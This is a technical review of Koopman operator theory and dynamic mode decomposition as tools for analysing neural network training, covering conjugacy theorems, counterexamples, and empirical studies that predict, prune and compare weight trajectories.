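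For plain gradient descent near a minimum, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c ranges over the curvatures of the loss in different directions. The eigenvalue is 0.9 when η = 0.1 and c = 1, and also when η = 0.01 and c = 10. If we keep the first minimum, where c = 1, but lower the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the eigenvalue becomes 0.99, and the new run is not smoothly conjugate to the original.

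### Mezić's theorem and the version in network papers

Equal Jacobians give a smooth conjugacy well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of a fixed point. Mezić states the result for a differential equation

dx/dt = Ax + v(x),

with a fixed point at the origin, where A is the Jacobian and v is the nonlinear remainder. He assumes that v has two continuous derivatives and that every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, so nearby states approach the origin exponentially fast. Then there is a C¹ change of coordinates y = h(x), with a C¹ inverse and with Dh(0) equal to the identity, that turns the equation into dy/dt = Ay on the whole basin of attraction.

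The proof starts from a theorem of Philip Hartman, which provides such a change of coordinates h̃ in some small region around the origin. Mezić surrounds the origin with a closed surface inside that region, chosen so that every trajectory crosses it exactly once. For a distant state x, run the system forward until it reaches the surface, at time t(x). Apply h̃ there, then run the linear system backward for the same length of time:

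h(x) = exp(−A t(x)) h̃(state at time t(x)).

The same construction works for a discrete map if the map is invertible. Gradient descent is invertible when the learning rate is below one divided by the largest curvature of the loss.

Two systems that meet these conditions are therefore C¹-conjugate on their basins if and only if their Jacobians are similar. If the Jacobians are similar, both systems are C¹-conjugate to the same linear system and hence to each other. The chain-rule argument gives the converse.

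Redman and colleagues credit Mezić's paper with a different claim. In their version, two discrete-time maps in the basins of stable fixed points are topologically conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues are the same. They introduce topological conjugacy as a smooth invertible mapping but then define it by continuity alone. A simple example shows how much depends on the difference. Take f(x) = 0.5x, g(y) = 0.25y and h(x) = x|x|. Then

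h(f(x)) = 0.5x · |0.5x| = 0.25 x|x| = g(h(x)).

The function h is continuous and increasing, and its inverse, which takes the square root of the magnitude and keeps the sign, is also continuous. So f and g are topologically conjugate, even though DMD on the coordinate returns an eigenvalue of 0.5 for one and 0.25 for the other. This doesn't contradict the chain-rule argument, because h has slope 0 at zero and its inverse has infinite slope there.

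Other powers of |x| connect any two multipliers between 0 and 1 in the same way. Gradient descent with multiplier 0.9 and gradient descent with multiplier 0.99 are topologically equivalent, although the second is about ten times slower. A multiplier of −0.5, which overshoots the minimum at every step, belongs to a different class from 0.5. A continuous invertible map of the line either preserves or reverses the order of points, so it can't turn a trajectory that stays on one side of the fixed point into one that alternates between sides.

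For invertible maps near stable fixed points, equal Jacobian eigenvalues are necessary for smooth conjugacy but not quite sufficient, because the Jordan structures can differ. For topological conjugacy, they are sufficient but far from necessary. A difference between two spectra therefore rules out a smooth change of coordinates, but even a difference measured without error doesn't rule out topological conjugacy. For network training, ruling out smooth conjugacy may be the more useful conclusion, since most people would want to distinguish a fast run from a slow one.

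Two systems can also have the same set of eigenvalues without being equivalent, because the multiplicities can differ. With polynomial observables, x → 0.5x on a line and (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.25y) on a plane both have the eigenvalues 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. But 0.25 belongs only to x² in the first system and to both x² and y in the second. The systems aren't even topologically conjugate, because no continuous invertible map turns a line into a plane. Mezić proposes estimating the dimension of the system behind a dataset by finding the principal eigenvalues, whose products generate all the others. For the system on the plane, this method would miss a dimension, because 0.25 is the square of 0.5 and so wouldn't be counted as principal.

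Training often violates the theorem's assumptions as well. In a network with two successive linear layers and no penalty on large weights, scaling one layer up and the next down leaves the loss unchanged, so each minimum lies on a curve of minima. The loss has zero curvature along that curve, so the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1 and the minimum isn't exponentially stable. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, also put kinks in the loss, so the update isn't smooth everywhere.

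### Why smoothness selects the eigenvalue

Eigenfunctions also carry over in the x|x| example, although it appears to conflict with that rule. The observable y has eigenvalue 0.25 for g, and its counterpart x|x| has eigenvalue 0.25 for f. Likewise, the signed square root of y has eigenvalue 0.5 for g. DMD missed x|x| and the signed square root because neither was in its dictionary.

If we allow all continuous observables, the two operators have the same eigenvalues, which include every nonzero number in the open unit disc. For f(x) = 0.5x, the function |x|ᵃ has eigenvalue 0.5ᵃ for any a > 0, which gives every number between 0 and 1, and complex powers give the rest. The same is true of g and every other contraction of the line, so we can't use these spectra to compare speeds.

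Derivatives narrow the list. If φ(0.5x) = λφ(x) and φ has m continuous derivatives, differentiating m times and setting x = 0 gives

0.5ᵐ φ⁽ᵐ⁾(0) = λ φ⁽ᵐ⁾(0).

Either λ = 0.5ᵐ or the m-th derivative of φ vanishes at the fixed point. For infinitely differentiable observables, the only possible eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Any other λ would make all the derivatives at zero vanish, so φ would have to shrink towards the origin faster than every power of x, but its eigenvalue equation allows it to shrink only like one fixed power. If we require only two derivatives, every λ of modulus below 0.25 is also possible. For example, |x|²·⁵ has eigenvalue 0.177. Limited smoothness therefore restricts only the slow eigenvalues.

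Requiring smooth eigenfunctions restricts the possible eigenvalues only when there is a fixed point or a trajectory that returns to where it started. Mezić notes that around any state that isn't a fixed point, one can choose coordinates in which the flow moves at constant speed in one direction, so every λ has a smooth local eigenfunction. A short segment of a training run that neither approaches a minimum nor repeats itself has no such restriction, and the eigenvalues fitted to it depend heavily on the dictionary.

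The step from C¹ to C² can matter too. Consider

(x, y) → (0.5x, 0.25y + x²).

The map (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.25y + x²) has the same Jacobian at the origin as the linear map (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.25y), and a C¹ change of coordinates turns one into the other. The new second coordinate is y + 5.77 x² ln|x|, whose first derivative is continuous but whose second derivative diverges at x = 0. No C² change of coordinates makes the two maps identical. The difference appears in a polynomial dictionary, where y becomes 0.25y + x² and x² becomes 0.25x², forming a Jordan block. The cause is resonance, which occurs when one eigenvalue is a product of others, as 0.25 = 0.5² is here. Mezić's account of smoother linearisations, in which the change of coordinates has a convergent power series, excludes resonance for this reason.

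Eigenfunctions contain information that eigenvalues lack. *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems* (2017) suggests constructing the conjugacy h directly from matching eigenfunctions. If φ₁, …, φₙ serve as coordinates for one system and ψ₁, …, ψₙ for the other, with the same eigenvalues in the same order, then h maps x to the state y where ψⱼ(y) = φⱼ(x) for every j. This is a much stronger test than comparing eigenvalues because it produces a candidate h that can be checked on new trajectories.

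### Systems that never settle

For one class of systems that keep moving forever, the eigenvalues completely describe the dynamics. Paul Halmos and John von Neumann published this theorem in 1942. It applies to invertible maps that preserve a probability distribution over states, are ergodic, and have a pure point spectrum. Ergodic means that a typical trajectory samples the whole distribution, and pure point spectrum means that sums of eigenfunctions can approximate every square-integrable observable. Two such systems are isomorphic if and only if their Koopman operators have the same eigenvalues. Isomorphic means that some invertible relabelling of states preserves the probabilities and matches the dynamics, except possibly on a set of states with probability zero. The relabelling need not be continuous.

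Rotation of a circle is the standard example of equal eigenvalues implying equivalent dynamics. If each step adds an angle α that is an irrational fraction of a full turn, the Koopman eigenfunctions are exp(imθ) for integers m, with eigenvalues exp(imα). A rotation by β has the same set of eigenvalues only if β equals α or −α, up to full turns. If β equals −α, reflecting the circle turns one rotation into the other.

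The theorem depends on how eigenfunctions multiply. In an ergodic system, each eigenvalue has only one eigenfunction up to a constant factor, and its modulus is constant. The constants can therefore be chosen so that the eigenfunctions for λ and μ always multiply to give the one for λμ. Pairing the two systems' eigenfunctions by eigenvalue then gives a correspondence between observables that preserves products. Relabelling states also preserves products, since the product of two observables at h(x) is the product of their values there. Godara and colleagues point out that a unitary operator, which preserves lengths and angles between observables, does not preserve products in general.

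This theorem could apply to a recurrent network that cycles indefinitely, but only to its motion on the cycle, since the approach to the cycle has no effect on long-run probabilities. It doesn't help with a training run that converges, because all the long-run probability is then on one state and the only eigenvalue is 1.

### Equal operators, different dynamics

The theorem fails without a pure point spectrum. Mezić recounts that whether equal spectra imply conjugacy was among the main questions of early ergodic theory, and that von Neumann and Andrei Kolmogorov showed that they do not. The clearest example is a pair of Bernoulli shifts, one using two symbols and the other three. In each shift, a state is a sequence of symbols that extends infinitely in both directions, each chosen independently, with all symbols equally likely. One step of the dynamics moves the whole sequence one place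 to the left.

Godara and colleagues explain why the two Koopman operators are equivalent. With two symbols, sⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on the symbol in position j. The constant function and all products of finitely many different sⱼ form an orthonormal basis for the observables. One time step turns s₀ into s₁ and s₀s₃ into s₁s₄, so the basis functions other than the constant form endless chains, and the operator moves each function to the next in its chain. There are infinitely many chains, but we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. With three symbols, each position needs two basis functions instead of one, but we can number the chains in the same way. Matching the chains one by one gives a unitary operator that converts one Koopman operator exactly into the other. Both have 1 as their only eigenvalue and the same continuous spectrum.

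The two shifts nevertheless have different dynamics. A sequence that repeats after n steps is determined by its first n symbols, so the two-symbol shift has 2ⁿ such sequences and the three-symbol shift has 3ⁿ. A conjugacy would match these sequences one to one, so no invertible relabelling, continuous or not, can turn one shift's dynamics into the other's. An isomorphism in Halmos and von Neumann's sense need not match the repeating sequences, since they have total probability zero, but it must preserve entropy, which measures how much new information each step reveals. The entropy is 1 bit per step for two symbols and about 1.58 bits for three, so the shifts are not isomorphic either.

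Godara and colleagues also attach to each shift an extra variable that halves at every step. The combined systems no longer preserve a smooth distribution of states, but their counts of repeating sequences still differ. The problem therefore also occurs in systems that do not preserve volume.

A system can have a continuous spectrum without being chaotic, as an example from Mezić shows, so Redman and colleagues' assumption that useful training avoids chaos doesn't rule one out. A similar example is a disc on which a point at distance r from the centre rotates by r radians per step. Every trajectory stays on its own circle and is predictable, but the rotation speeds fill an interval, which makes the spectrum continuous. A recurrent network with undamped oscillations whose frequency depends on their amplitude would have the same property.

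### One counter stored in two ways

DMD can also give different eigenvalues for equivalent dynamics. Suppose two recurrent networks each count from 0 to 6 and start again, storing the count s in two units whose activations lie on a circle. The first network puts s at the angle 2πs/7 (frequency 1), and the second puts it at 6πs/7 (frequency 3).

At every step the first network's activations rotate by about 51 degrees and the second's by about 154. Plain DMD fits both perfectly, returning the eigenvalues 0.623 ± 0.782i for the first and −0.901 ± 0.434i for the second. The spectral distance is 1.56, out of a maximum of 2 for points on the unit circle. Anyone relying on that distance would conclude that the networks work quite differently.

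The full Koopman operator acts on the seven-dimensional space of all functions of the seven states. Its eigenfunctions are exp(2πims/7) for m from 0 to 6, and its eigenvalues for both networks are the seven seventh roots of unity. The relabelling multiplies each angle by 3. On the seven stored points, multiplying by 5 reverses this, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7.

Using products of activations fixes the fit, but using delays doesn't, because each unit's activation contains only one frequency however long we record it. The table lists the nonzero eigenvalues that DMD returns with different dictionaries, where m stands for the eigenvalue exp(2πim/7).

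| Dictionary | Frequency-1 network | Frequency-3 network |
|---|---|---|
| The two activations | ±1 | ±3 |
| All products up to degree 2 | 0, ±1, ±2 | 0, ±1, ±3 |
| All products up to degree 3 | 0, ±1, ±2, ±3 | 0, ±1, ±2, ±3 |

At degree 2 the distance falls to about 0.35, and at degree 3 it is zero.

If two systems each permute a finite set of states and the dictionary is complete, equal eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity, imply that the systems are conjugate. The sum of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues equals the number of states that return to themselves after k steps, and these counts determine how many cycles there are of each length. Two permutations with the same number of cycles of each length are conjugate.

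Seven states may not be the right description of the networks. If noise can push the activations to other points on the circle, the state space is the whole circle. Multiplying angles by 3 then sends three different angles to the same angle, so it is no longer invertible, and rotations by 51 and 154 degrees are not even topologically conjugate. In practice, the same noise can cause different errors in the two networks. If it shifts the activations by a seventh of a turn, the count changes by 1 in the first network but by 2 in the second, because neighbouring points among the second network's seven states represent counts that differ by 2.

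### Semi-conjugacy

Sometimes one network contains another's dynamics and more. A network that counts to 14 also counts to 7 if we look only at the remainder on division by 7. Taking the remainder is an example of a semi-conjugacy, a map h from the states of f to the states of g that satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) and reaches every state of g, but may send several states of f to the same one. For a trained network with hundreds of units and a task that needs only a few variables, semi-conjugacy probably describes what we expect better than conjugacy does.

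The calculation at the start of this section didn't use the inverse of h, so it still applies when h has no inverse. Each eigenfunction for g gives one for f with the same eigenvalue, provided its composition with h is an admissible observable. The smaller system's eigenvalues are then a subset of the larger one's, just as the seventh roots of unity are among the fourteenth roots.

Redman and colleagues propose the converse, inferring a smooth semi-conjugacy when one set of eigenvalues contains the other. This inference is valid for cycles but not in general, and the maps x → 0.5x and y → 0.25y are again a counterexample. With polynomial observables, the first map's eigenvalues are the powers of 0.5, which include all the second map's eigenvalues, the powers of 0.25. A semi-conjugacy h from the first map to the second would have to satisfy h(0.5x) = 0.25h(x). If h has two continuous derivatives,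 it must be a multiple of x², which cannot take both positive and negative values. It therefore cannot cover the whole y line, so there is no C² semi-conjugacy from the first map to the second.

### Several attractors

Many trained recurrent networks store different memories at different stable fixed points. As explained in the first section, no continuous, invertible change of coordinates can make such a system linear everywhere. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) prove in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* that, under mild conditions, adding observables to embed the system in a linear one with many more dimensions also fails.

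A single unit that updates by x → tanh(2x) shows the reason. It has stable fixed points at about −0.96 and 0.96, which can store one bit, and an unstable one at 0. From any x₀ between 0 and 0.96, the state approaches 0.96 forward in time and 0 backward in time. For any continuous eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ, the value after k steps is λᵏφ(x₀), where negative k gives earlier states.

- If |λ| is less than 1, the value grows without limit as we go backward. But φ is continuous at 0, so its values near 0 are bounded, and φ(x₀) must be zero.
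- If |λ| is greater than 1, the same argument at 0.96 gives φ(x₀) = 0.
- If |λ| = 1 but λ isn't 1, the value rotates forever and can't settle, although the state does. Again φ(x₀) = 0.
- If λ = 1, the value never changes, so φ is equal at 0, at x₀ and at 0.96.

In every case φ takes the same value at 0 and 0.96 and, by symmetry, at −0.96. The same is true of generalised eigenfunctions, so no finite set of continuous observables that evolves linearly can distinguish the two memories.

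Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for omega-limit sets, the sets of states that trajectories approach in the long run, which include cycles as well as fixed points. Any continuous embedding in a finite-dimensional linear system makes them all indistinguishable. They also show that approximate embeddings learned from data acquire this property as the number of samples grows and the interval between samples shrinks, so collecting more data makes this failure more likely.

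Discontinuous observables avoid the restriction. In the example, the sign of x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. It identifies the stored bit exactly but jumps at the boundary between the basins. The other option is to fit a separate linear model in each basin, where Mezić's theorem can apply, and compare networks basin by basin.

Matching every basin doesn't establish a smooth conjugacy between the whole networks. Suppose a one-variable system has three stable fixed points with eigenvalues 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from left to right, and another system has them in the order 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Each basin in one system has a smoothly conjugate partner in the other. But a conjugacy of the whole line must preserve or reverse the order of the fixed points, and neither order matches the eigenvalues.

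## Can a linear model follow a network's weights through training?

To apply DMD to training, an analyst saves the weights after every update or epoch and uses them as the snapshots. Multiplying repeatedly by the fitted matrix then predicts later weights without computing gradients. Several groups tried this in 2020, mostly hoping to reduce the computation training requires. Their results also give some evidence about whether the fitted eigenvalues describe training, although a model can predict weights well for a while and still have the wrong eigenvalues.

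### Where the linear model is exact

Consider a network with a single linear layer. Let w be its weights, x a matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and y a matrix of targets. With the loss ½‖y − wx‖², gradient descent on the whole training set gives

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ(I − ηxxᵀ) + ηyxᵀ.

The next weights are a fixed linear function of the current ones plus a constant. The weights and the constant observable therefore span an invariant subspace, with eigenvalues 1 and 1 − ηc for each eigenvalue c of xxᵀ. Larger networks are nonlinear, and ordinary training practice causes problems even for this network.

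A learning-rate schedule changes η, and the eigenvalues change with it. *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (Dogra and Redman, 2020) used the rate 8/(1000 + k) at step k in some experiments. With plain gradient descent at this rate, the error in a direction of curvature c would shrink roughly as (1000 + k) to the power −8c. A finite sum of exponentials can approximate this decay over a short window, but not indefinitely.

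Momentum makes the weights an incomplete state. Take one weight with its minimum at zero and ηc = 0.1, so that plain gradient descent has the eigenvalue 0.9. Adding momentum of 0.9 changes the rule to

wₖ₊₁ = 1.8wₖ − 0.9wₖ₋₁,

with eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.3i, and the weight now oscillates with a period of about 20 steps. As with the standing wave, DMD finds this pair only if the snapshots include the previous value. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, so its full state is three times as long as the list of weights, and its update is not linear in that state.

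### Noise and the expected evolution

With random minibatches, we use the stochastic Koopman operator, which averages over the possible next states. For the linear network, this replaces xxᵀ and yxᵀ with their averages over batches, which again gives a fixed linear rule. The rule's eigenvalues describe the average of many runs from the same starting point, and a single run can behave quite differently.

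Suppose that each batch multiplies the error in one weight by either 1 or −1.2, with equal probability, because the learning rate is too high for half the batches. The average multiplier is −0.1, so the expected error shrinks tenfold at every step, but only because positive and negative errors cancel. In any individual run the error never shrinks, and over time it grows by about 10 per cent per step. A linear model fitted to the weights alone does not capture this growth. The Koopman operator does, because the squared error is also an observable and has the eigenvalue 1.22, the average of 1 and 1.44. In a deterministic system, products of eigenvalues are also eigenvalues, so the squared error would have the eigenvalue (−0.1)² = 0.01. That rule does not carry over to noisy training.

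High dimension adds the problem of automatic perfect fits when weights outnumber snapshots. The early experiments differ mainly in how they deal with it.

### Predicting weights one unit at a time

Dogra and Redman grouped each unit's incoming weights with its bias and fitted a separate matrix to each group. In a network of n layers with n units each, which has about n³ weights, predicting one step takes on the order of n⁴ operations with a matrix per unit and n⁶ with a single matrix for all the weights. An ordinary training step on a batch of j examples takes at least jn³, so the per-unit version should need fewer operations when the batch is much larger than the layer width. They justify the split by linearising near a stable fixed point. But the linearised system's matrix can couple every weight to every other, so only tests can show whether the split makes the predictions worse.

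Their first test network solves differential equations and has layers of 1, 10, 10 and 2 units, with 152 weights and biases in total. They trained it on the same batch at every step, which removed the noise that random batches cause. They recorded the weights from steps 35,000 to 45,000 of a 60,000-step run and predicted the weights from there. The second network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has three hidden layers of 20 units and about 16,750 parameters, and was trained on random batches of 64. They recorded its weights during the third to fifth epochs and predicted them for the next two. They trained from 25 random initialisations in each setting. Adagrad and Adadelta, like Adam, adapt the step size for each weight.

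| Network | Optimiser | Runs in which prediction lowered the loss | Ordinary steps matched per predicted step (median) | Speed-up within the window (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solver | Adam | 84% | 0.85 | 98× |
| Equation solver | Adagrad | 92% | 1.00 | 132× |
| Equation solver | Adadelta | 100% | 1.00 | 141× |
| Digit classifier | Adadelta | 100% | 0.97 | 15× |

Each group had far more snapshots than weights, so a good fit was not guaranteed. In the ten most accurate Adadelta runs of the equation solver, the median error was 0.44 per cent of the distance a weight moved.

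The speed-ups only compare predicted steps with the ordinary steps they replace. The digit classifier still needed five ordinary epochs before the two predicted ones. Even if fitting the matrices took no time, that would be about seven epochs of progress in the time of 5.13, an overall speed-up of less than 1.4 times. The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because Dogra and Redman report that the equation solver's Adadelta trajectories were largely straight lines by that point in training. They cite the digit classifier's curved predicted trajectories as evidence that the method does more than extend straight lines.

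In a smaller test on a perceptron with four inputs and two outputs, the crudest model helped most. It multiplied each weight by its own constant at every step, so the weights grew or decayed exponentially, faster than in real training. The task only required relevant weights to exceed 1 and irrelevant ones to stay below one half, so overshooting did no harm and the network reached its best performance sooner. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the model correctly predicts how the weights change in training.

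### Jumping ahead during training

Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020), in *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, alternated between training a network and predicting its weights with DMD. The network has about 2.9 million weights and estimates a pollutant's concentration at 2,670 points from six physical parameters. After every 14 ordinary training steps, they fitted DMD to each layer's weights, replaced the weights with the prediction for 55 steps ahead, and resumed training with Adam. The training and validation losses were about a hundred times lower than without the DMD predictions.

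They chose these settings after trying 2 to 20 snapshots and jumps of 5 to 100 steps. Longer jumps improved the loss up to a point and then made it worse, however many snapshots they used. By their count, one fit takes about as many operations as one training step on the 800 training examples. But Dogra and Redman write that this approach did not significantly reduce the computation required.

The largest layer has 2.67 million weights, but 14 snapshots give only 13 pairs, so the matrix will reproduce those pairs almost perfectly whatever the dynamics are. Jumping along the recent trend also resembles temporarily raising the learning rate, which could lower the loss even if the eigenvalues were badly wrong.

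### Using modes to prune

Manojlović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 1,000 epochs and analysed the weights and the loss, using time delays for the loss. When they fitted the weights, important eigenvalues lay near 0 after 50 epochs, and others gathered around 1 as the window grew to 500. They propose using this as a signal to stop training. But an eigenvalue near 1 only shows that the corresponding mode changes little from one epoch to the next, which also happens when the loss plateaus or during a slow, steady drift.

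They also used the modes to prune the networks, permanently setting some weights to zero. The mode with eigenvalue 1 is the part of the trajectory that does not change, so it estimates where the weights will settle. After 100 epochs, they reconstructed the weights from this mode and any modes with larger coefficients, then zeroed every weight whose reconstructed value fell below a threshold. The pruned networks had about 75 per cent of their weights at zero, and their training loss was equal to or lower than that of the unpruned ones.

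*An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2021) develops the idea into a class of algorithms called Koopman-based pruning. According to Mezić and colleagues, its key result is that two standard approaches are special cases, one removing the smallest weights and the other scoring weights by their gradients. The mode expansion makes this plausible. Once training has settled, only the mode with eigenvalue 1 remains, and dropping its small entries removes the smallest weights. Earlier on, the change in the weights at each step is

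wₖ₊₁ − wₖ = Σⱼ (λⱼ − 1) λⱼᵏ φⱼ(w₀) **v**ⱼ,

so the other modes show which weights are still moving, much as gradients do. Pruning only needs a rough ranking of the weights, which can be right even when the eigenvalues are not.

### Data augmentation and correlated weights

Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues (2022), in *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training*, argue that DMD is unsuited to realistic training. They take the one-layer linear network and add data augmentation, which alters the training examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping images. The data now differ at every epoch:

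wₖ₊₁ = wₖ(I − ηₖxₖxₖᵀ) + ηₖyₖxₖᵀ.

They describe the result as highly nonlinear, with a different operator at each epoch, and conclude that one cannot expect DMD to perform well. The operator does change, but each update is still a linear function of the weights plus a constant. If the learning rate is fixed and the augmentations come from a fixed distribution, the expected update is the same function at every epoch. The example shows that one matrix cannot reproduce a single augmented run exactly, but it does not show whether the average dynamics could be estimated from many runs.

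Their experiments are stronger evidence against DMD than the example. They trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and fitted a matrix per unit, as Dogra and Redman had. At rank 10 the model failed to follow training, and at rank 90 it was unstable and oscillated. DMD also failed on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, without any augmentation. *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model* (Brokman, Betser and Turjeman, 2023) presents the same argument and tests. These results are compatible with the earlier successes, which used a snapshot at every step and predicted only part of a run from each fit, whereas here one fit had to cover the whole run from one snapshot per epoch. A rank of 90 is also close to the number of epochs, so overfitting may explain part of the instability.

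Their alternative, correlation mode decomposition (CMD), makes no assumption about how the weights change over time. It approximates each weight's trajectory as

wᵢ(k) ≈ aᵢ w_m(k) + bᵢ,

where w_m is the recorded trajectory of one reference weight. The algorithm samples about 1,000 weights, clusters them by the absolute correlation of their trajectories, and picks the weight in each cluster that correlates best with the others. It then assigns every remaining weight to its most correlated reference and finds aᵢ and bᵢ by least squares. Turjeman and colleagues needed 12 clusters for the small network. For ResNet-18, two clusters gave the best test accuracy.

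Brokman and colleagues adapted CMD to run during training and raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 90.9 to 92.4 per cent. Two methods that only average weights over time reached 92.2 and 92.3 per cent. Their difference from CMD is within the spread of repeated runs, so most of CMD's gain probably comes from smoothing the weights.

CMD suggests that weight trajectories have few distinct shapes, but it can't replace DMD for comparing dynamics. It fits no operator, so it has no eigenvalues, and Brokman and colleagues note that it cannot directly extrapolate. Weights that decay at different rates can also be highly correlated. Over 100 epochs, a weight multiplied by 0.9 each epoch and one multiplied by 0.95 have a correlation of about 0.95, although the second takes about twice as long to halve.

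### Which weights are predictable

Later work has shifted towards identifying which parts of a network a local linear model can predict. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) used the weight changes from five past steps to predict the change over the next five. They studied 30 combinations of architecture and training method on CIFAR-10, where a step was one epoch, and three Pythia language models of 70 to 410 million parameters, where a step was 1,000 updates.

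One of their measures applies to any predictor that only combines recent updates, as their version of DMD does. Let R be the length of the part of the future movement outside the span of those updates, divided by the length of the whole movement. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual movement is at most √(1 − R²), so if R is 0.8, the cosine cannot exceed 0.6, however good the fit.

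They found that large weight matrices were mostly unpredictable as a whole but contained small groups of predictable weights, which shifted during training. Biases and normalisation parameters had simpler dynamics, and DMD predicted their direction better than that of the large matrices in all 32 trajectories compared. DMD was also more reliable than a straight-line fit at identifying weights that would keep moving in the same direction. Wang and colleagues similarly found that predicting selected parameters can be more reliable than predicting all of them. Their 2026 method, Predictive Differential Training, uses DMD forecasts to speed up training.

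*Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) retrains a small network as the data change over time and models how the weights change from one retraining to the next, rather than within a single training run. In one case, 99.5 per cent of the weights followed a linear trend instead of settling. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut that share to 3.4 per cent and restored the accuracy of the network running on predicted weights to 100 per cent. A steady drift has no fixed point, and a linear model can reproduce it only with a Jordan block at eigenvalue 1, so the penalty brought the system closer to what the theory assumes.

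### What a good forecast says about the eigenvalues

Consider two weights that both start at 0 and move by 1 in the first step:

(1 − 0.999ᵏ)/0.001 and (1.001ᵏ − 1)/0.001.

Suppose two weights start at 0 and move by 1 in the first step. Each later move is 0.999 times the previous one for the first weight and 1.001 times for the second, so the first has eigenvalues 1 and 0.999 and the second has 1 and 1.001. After 20 steps the weights are at 19.8 and 20.2, so a predictor with an error of 2 per cent could not tell them apart. After 1,000 steps they are at about 632 and 1,717. The first is converging to 1,000, while the second grows without limit. A forecast used to save computing time may therefore not show whether training converges.

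A forecast that clearly beats a straight line constrains the eigenvalues of modes that change substantially within the window. It provides almost no information about modes that died out earlier or have yet to grow.

A forecast can be poor even when the eigenvalues are right. If each training step multiplies a weight by 0.9 and adds fresh noise, a predictor with exactly the right eigenvalue explains only 12 per cent of the variance ten steps ahead. An analyst could still estimate the 0.9 accurately from a long enough recording. A better test of an eigenvalue is whether it recurs when the analyst refits on a neighbouring window or repeats the run with different batches.

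## Can spectra tell whether two training runs are equivalent?

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is a useful first case because we can calculate its eigenvalues exactly. For two weights with the loss ½(w₁² + 4w₂²), the curvatures are 1 and 4. At learning rate η, each update multiplies w₁ by 1 − η and w₂ by 1 − 4η. A rate of 0.1 gives the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.6, and a rate of 0.05 gives 0.95 and 0.8.

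Both runs converge to the same solution, w₁ = w₂ = 0, but they are not smoothly conjugate. The slower run is nearly the same as the faster one at half speed. Two of its steps multiply the weights by 0.9025 and 0.64, compared with 0.9 and 0.6 for one step of the faster run. Conjugacy matches runs step for step, so a difference in speed makes them non-conjugate. In this example we can correct for speed, since (1 − λ)/η recovers the curvatures 1 and 4 from either run. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam have no equally simple correction.

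Two training runs can also have equal spectra even though the networks learn different tasks. In the one-layer linear network from the previous section, the eigenvalues depend on the training inputs but not on the targets. Suppose one network learns from a set of images whether a digit is even, and another learns from the same images whether it is greater than 4. With the same learning rate, they have the same spectrum but reach different solutions. Their training dynamics are still equivalent, because adding the difference between the two solutions to the weights turns any trajectory of one network into a trajectory of the other. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) studies what a network learns during training by linking directions in the weight trajectory to changes in the network's output.

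### From weights to a spectrum

The most direct attempt to compare real training runs by their spectra is a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Redman and colleagues. In *Shedding Light on the Blackbox*, Redman calls it the first rigorous comparison of training dynamics. Mezić and colleagues write in their 2026 review that the Koopman operator's spectral geometry is "a natural invariant for characterizing neural network training dynamics". Redman and Mezić both co-wrote the 2024 paper, so neither judgement is independent.

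Estimating the eigenvalues well requires several trajectories of the same system, but networks that start from unrelated weights may converge to different minima. Redman and colleagues therefore trained each network once from a random initialisation and nine more times from copies of that initialisation, with each weight perturbed by about 0.1 per cent. For the fully connected networks, all ten runs used the same batches in the same order, and the copies finished with almost the same test loss as the original. They take the similar losses as evidence that the ten runs stayed in one basin. This evidence is weak, since permuting the hidden units also preserves the loss, but the perturbation is small enough to make the conclusion plausible. The shared batch order is a drawback because the stochastic Koopman operator averages over batches, and repeating a run with identical batches adds little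 to that average.

They then fitted DMD to only the weights between each network's last hidden layer and its output. They argue that these weights determine how the earlier layers change, because gradients pass back through them, and that using fewer weights keeps the computation manageable. But the gradients also depend on the earlier weights, so the output weights are not a complete state. In a network with 40 hidden units trained on MNIST, the output weights make up only about 1 per cent of the parameters. Stacking delayed copies of them, as Redman and colleagues did, can recover some of the missing information.

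They kept the ten leading modes from each fit, after checking that a few principal components held most of the variance. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) supports the idea that weights move in few directions, reporting that a single component held 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in the attention weights of small transformers. Ten components are probably enough to reconstruct the weights, but they may not be enough to find the right eigenvalues, because a direction with very little variance can still affect the dynamics, as the polynomial example showed.

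Redman and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the observables, the number of modes and other settings. They tried to limit this dependence by using delays and a version of DMD that computes a residual for each mode.

### How the shuffle test works

The last step is to compute the Wasserstein distance between two lists of eigenvalues and decide whether it is large. Redman and colleagues find the one-to-one matching between the lists with the smallest total distance, then toss a coin for each matched pair to decide whether the two eigenvalues swap lists. After 100 such shuffles, they report the percentage in which the distance is at least as large as the original distance. A low percentage counts as evidence that the spectra differ. They rejected pooling the lists and dividing the eigenvalues at random because this could produce unnatural spectra, for instance with only slow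 modes or no fixed point.

This restricted shuffle only swaps partners, which doesn't change the distance between them, so the original matching is still available after every shuffle and gives the same overall distance. The shuffled distance can therefore equal the true distance but never exceed it. The percentage measures how often the original matching is still optimal, which depends on how far apart partners are compared with the spacing between neighbouring pairs.

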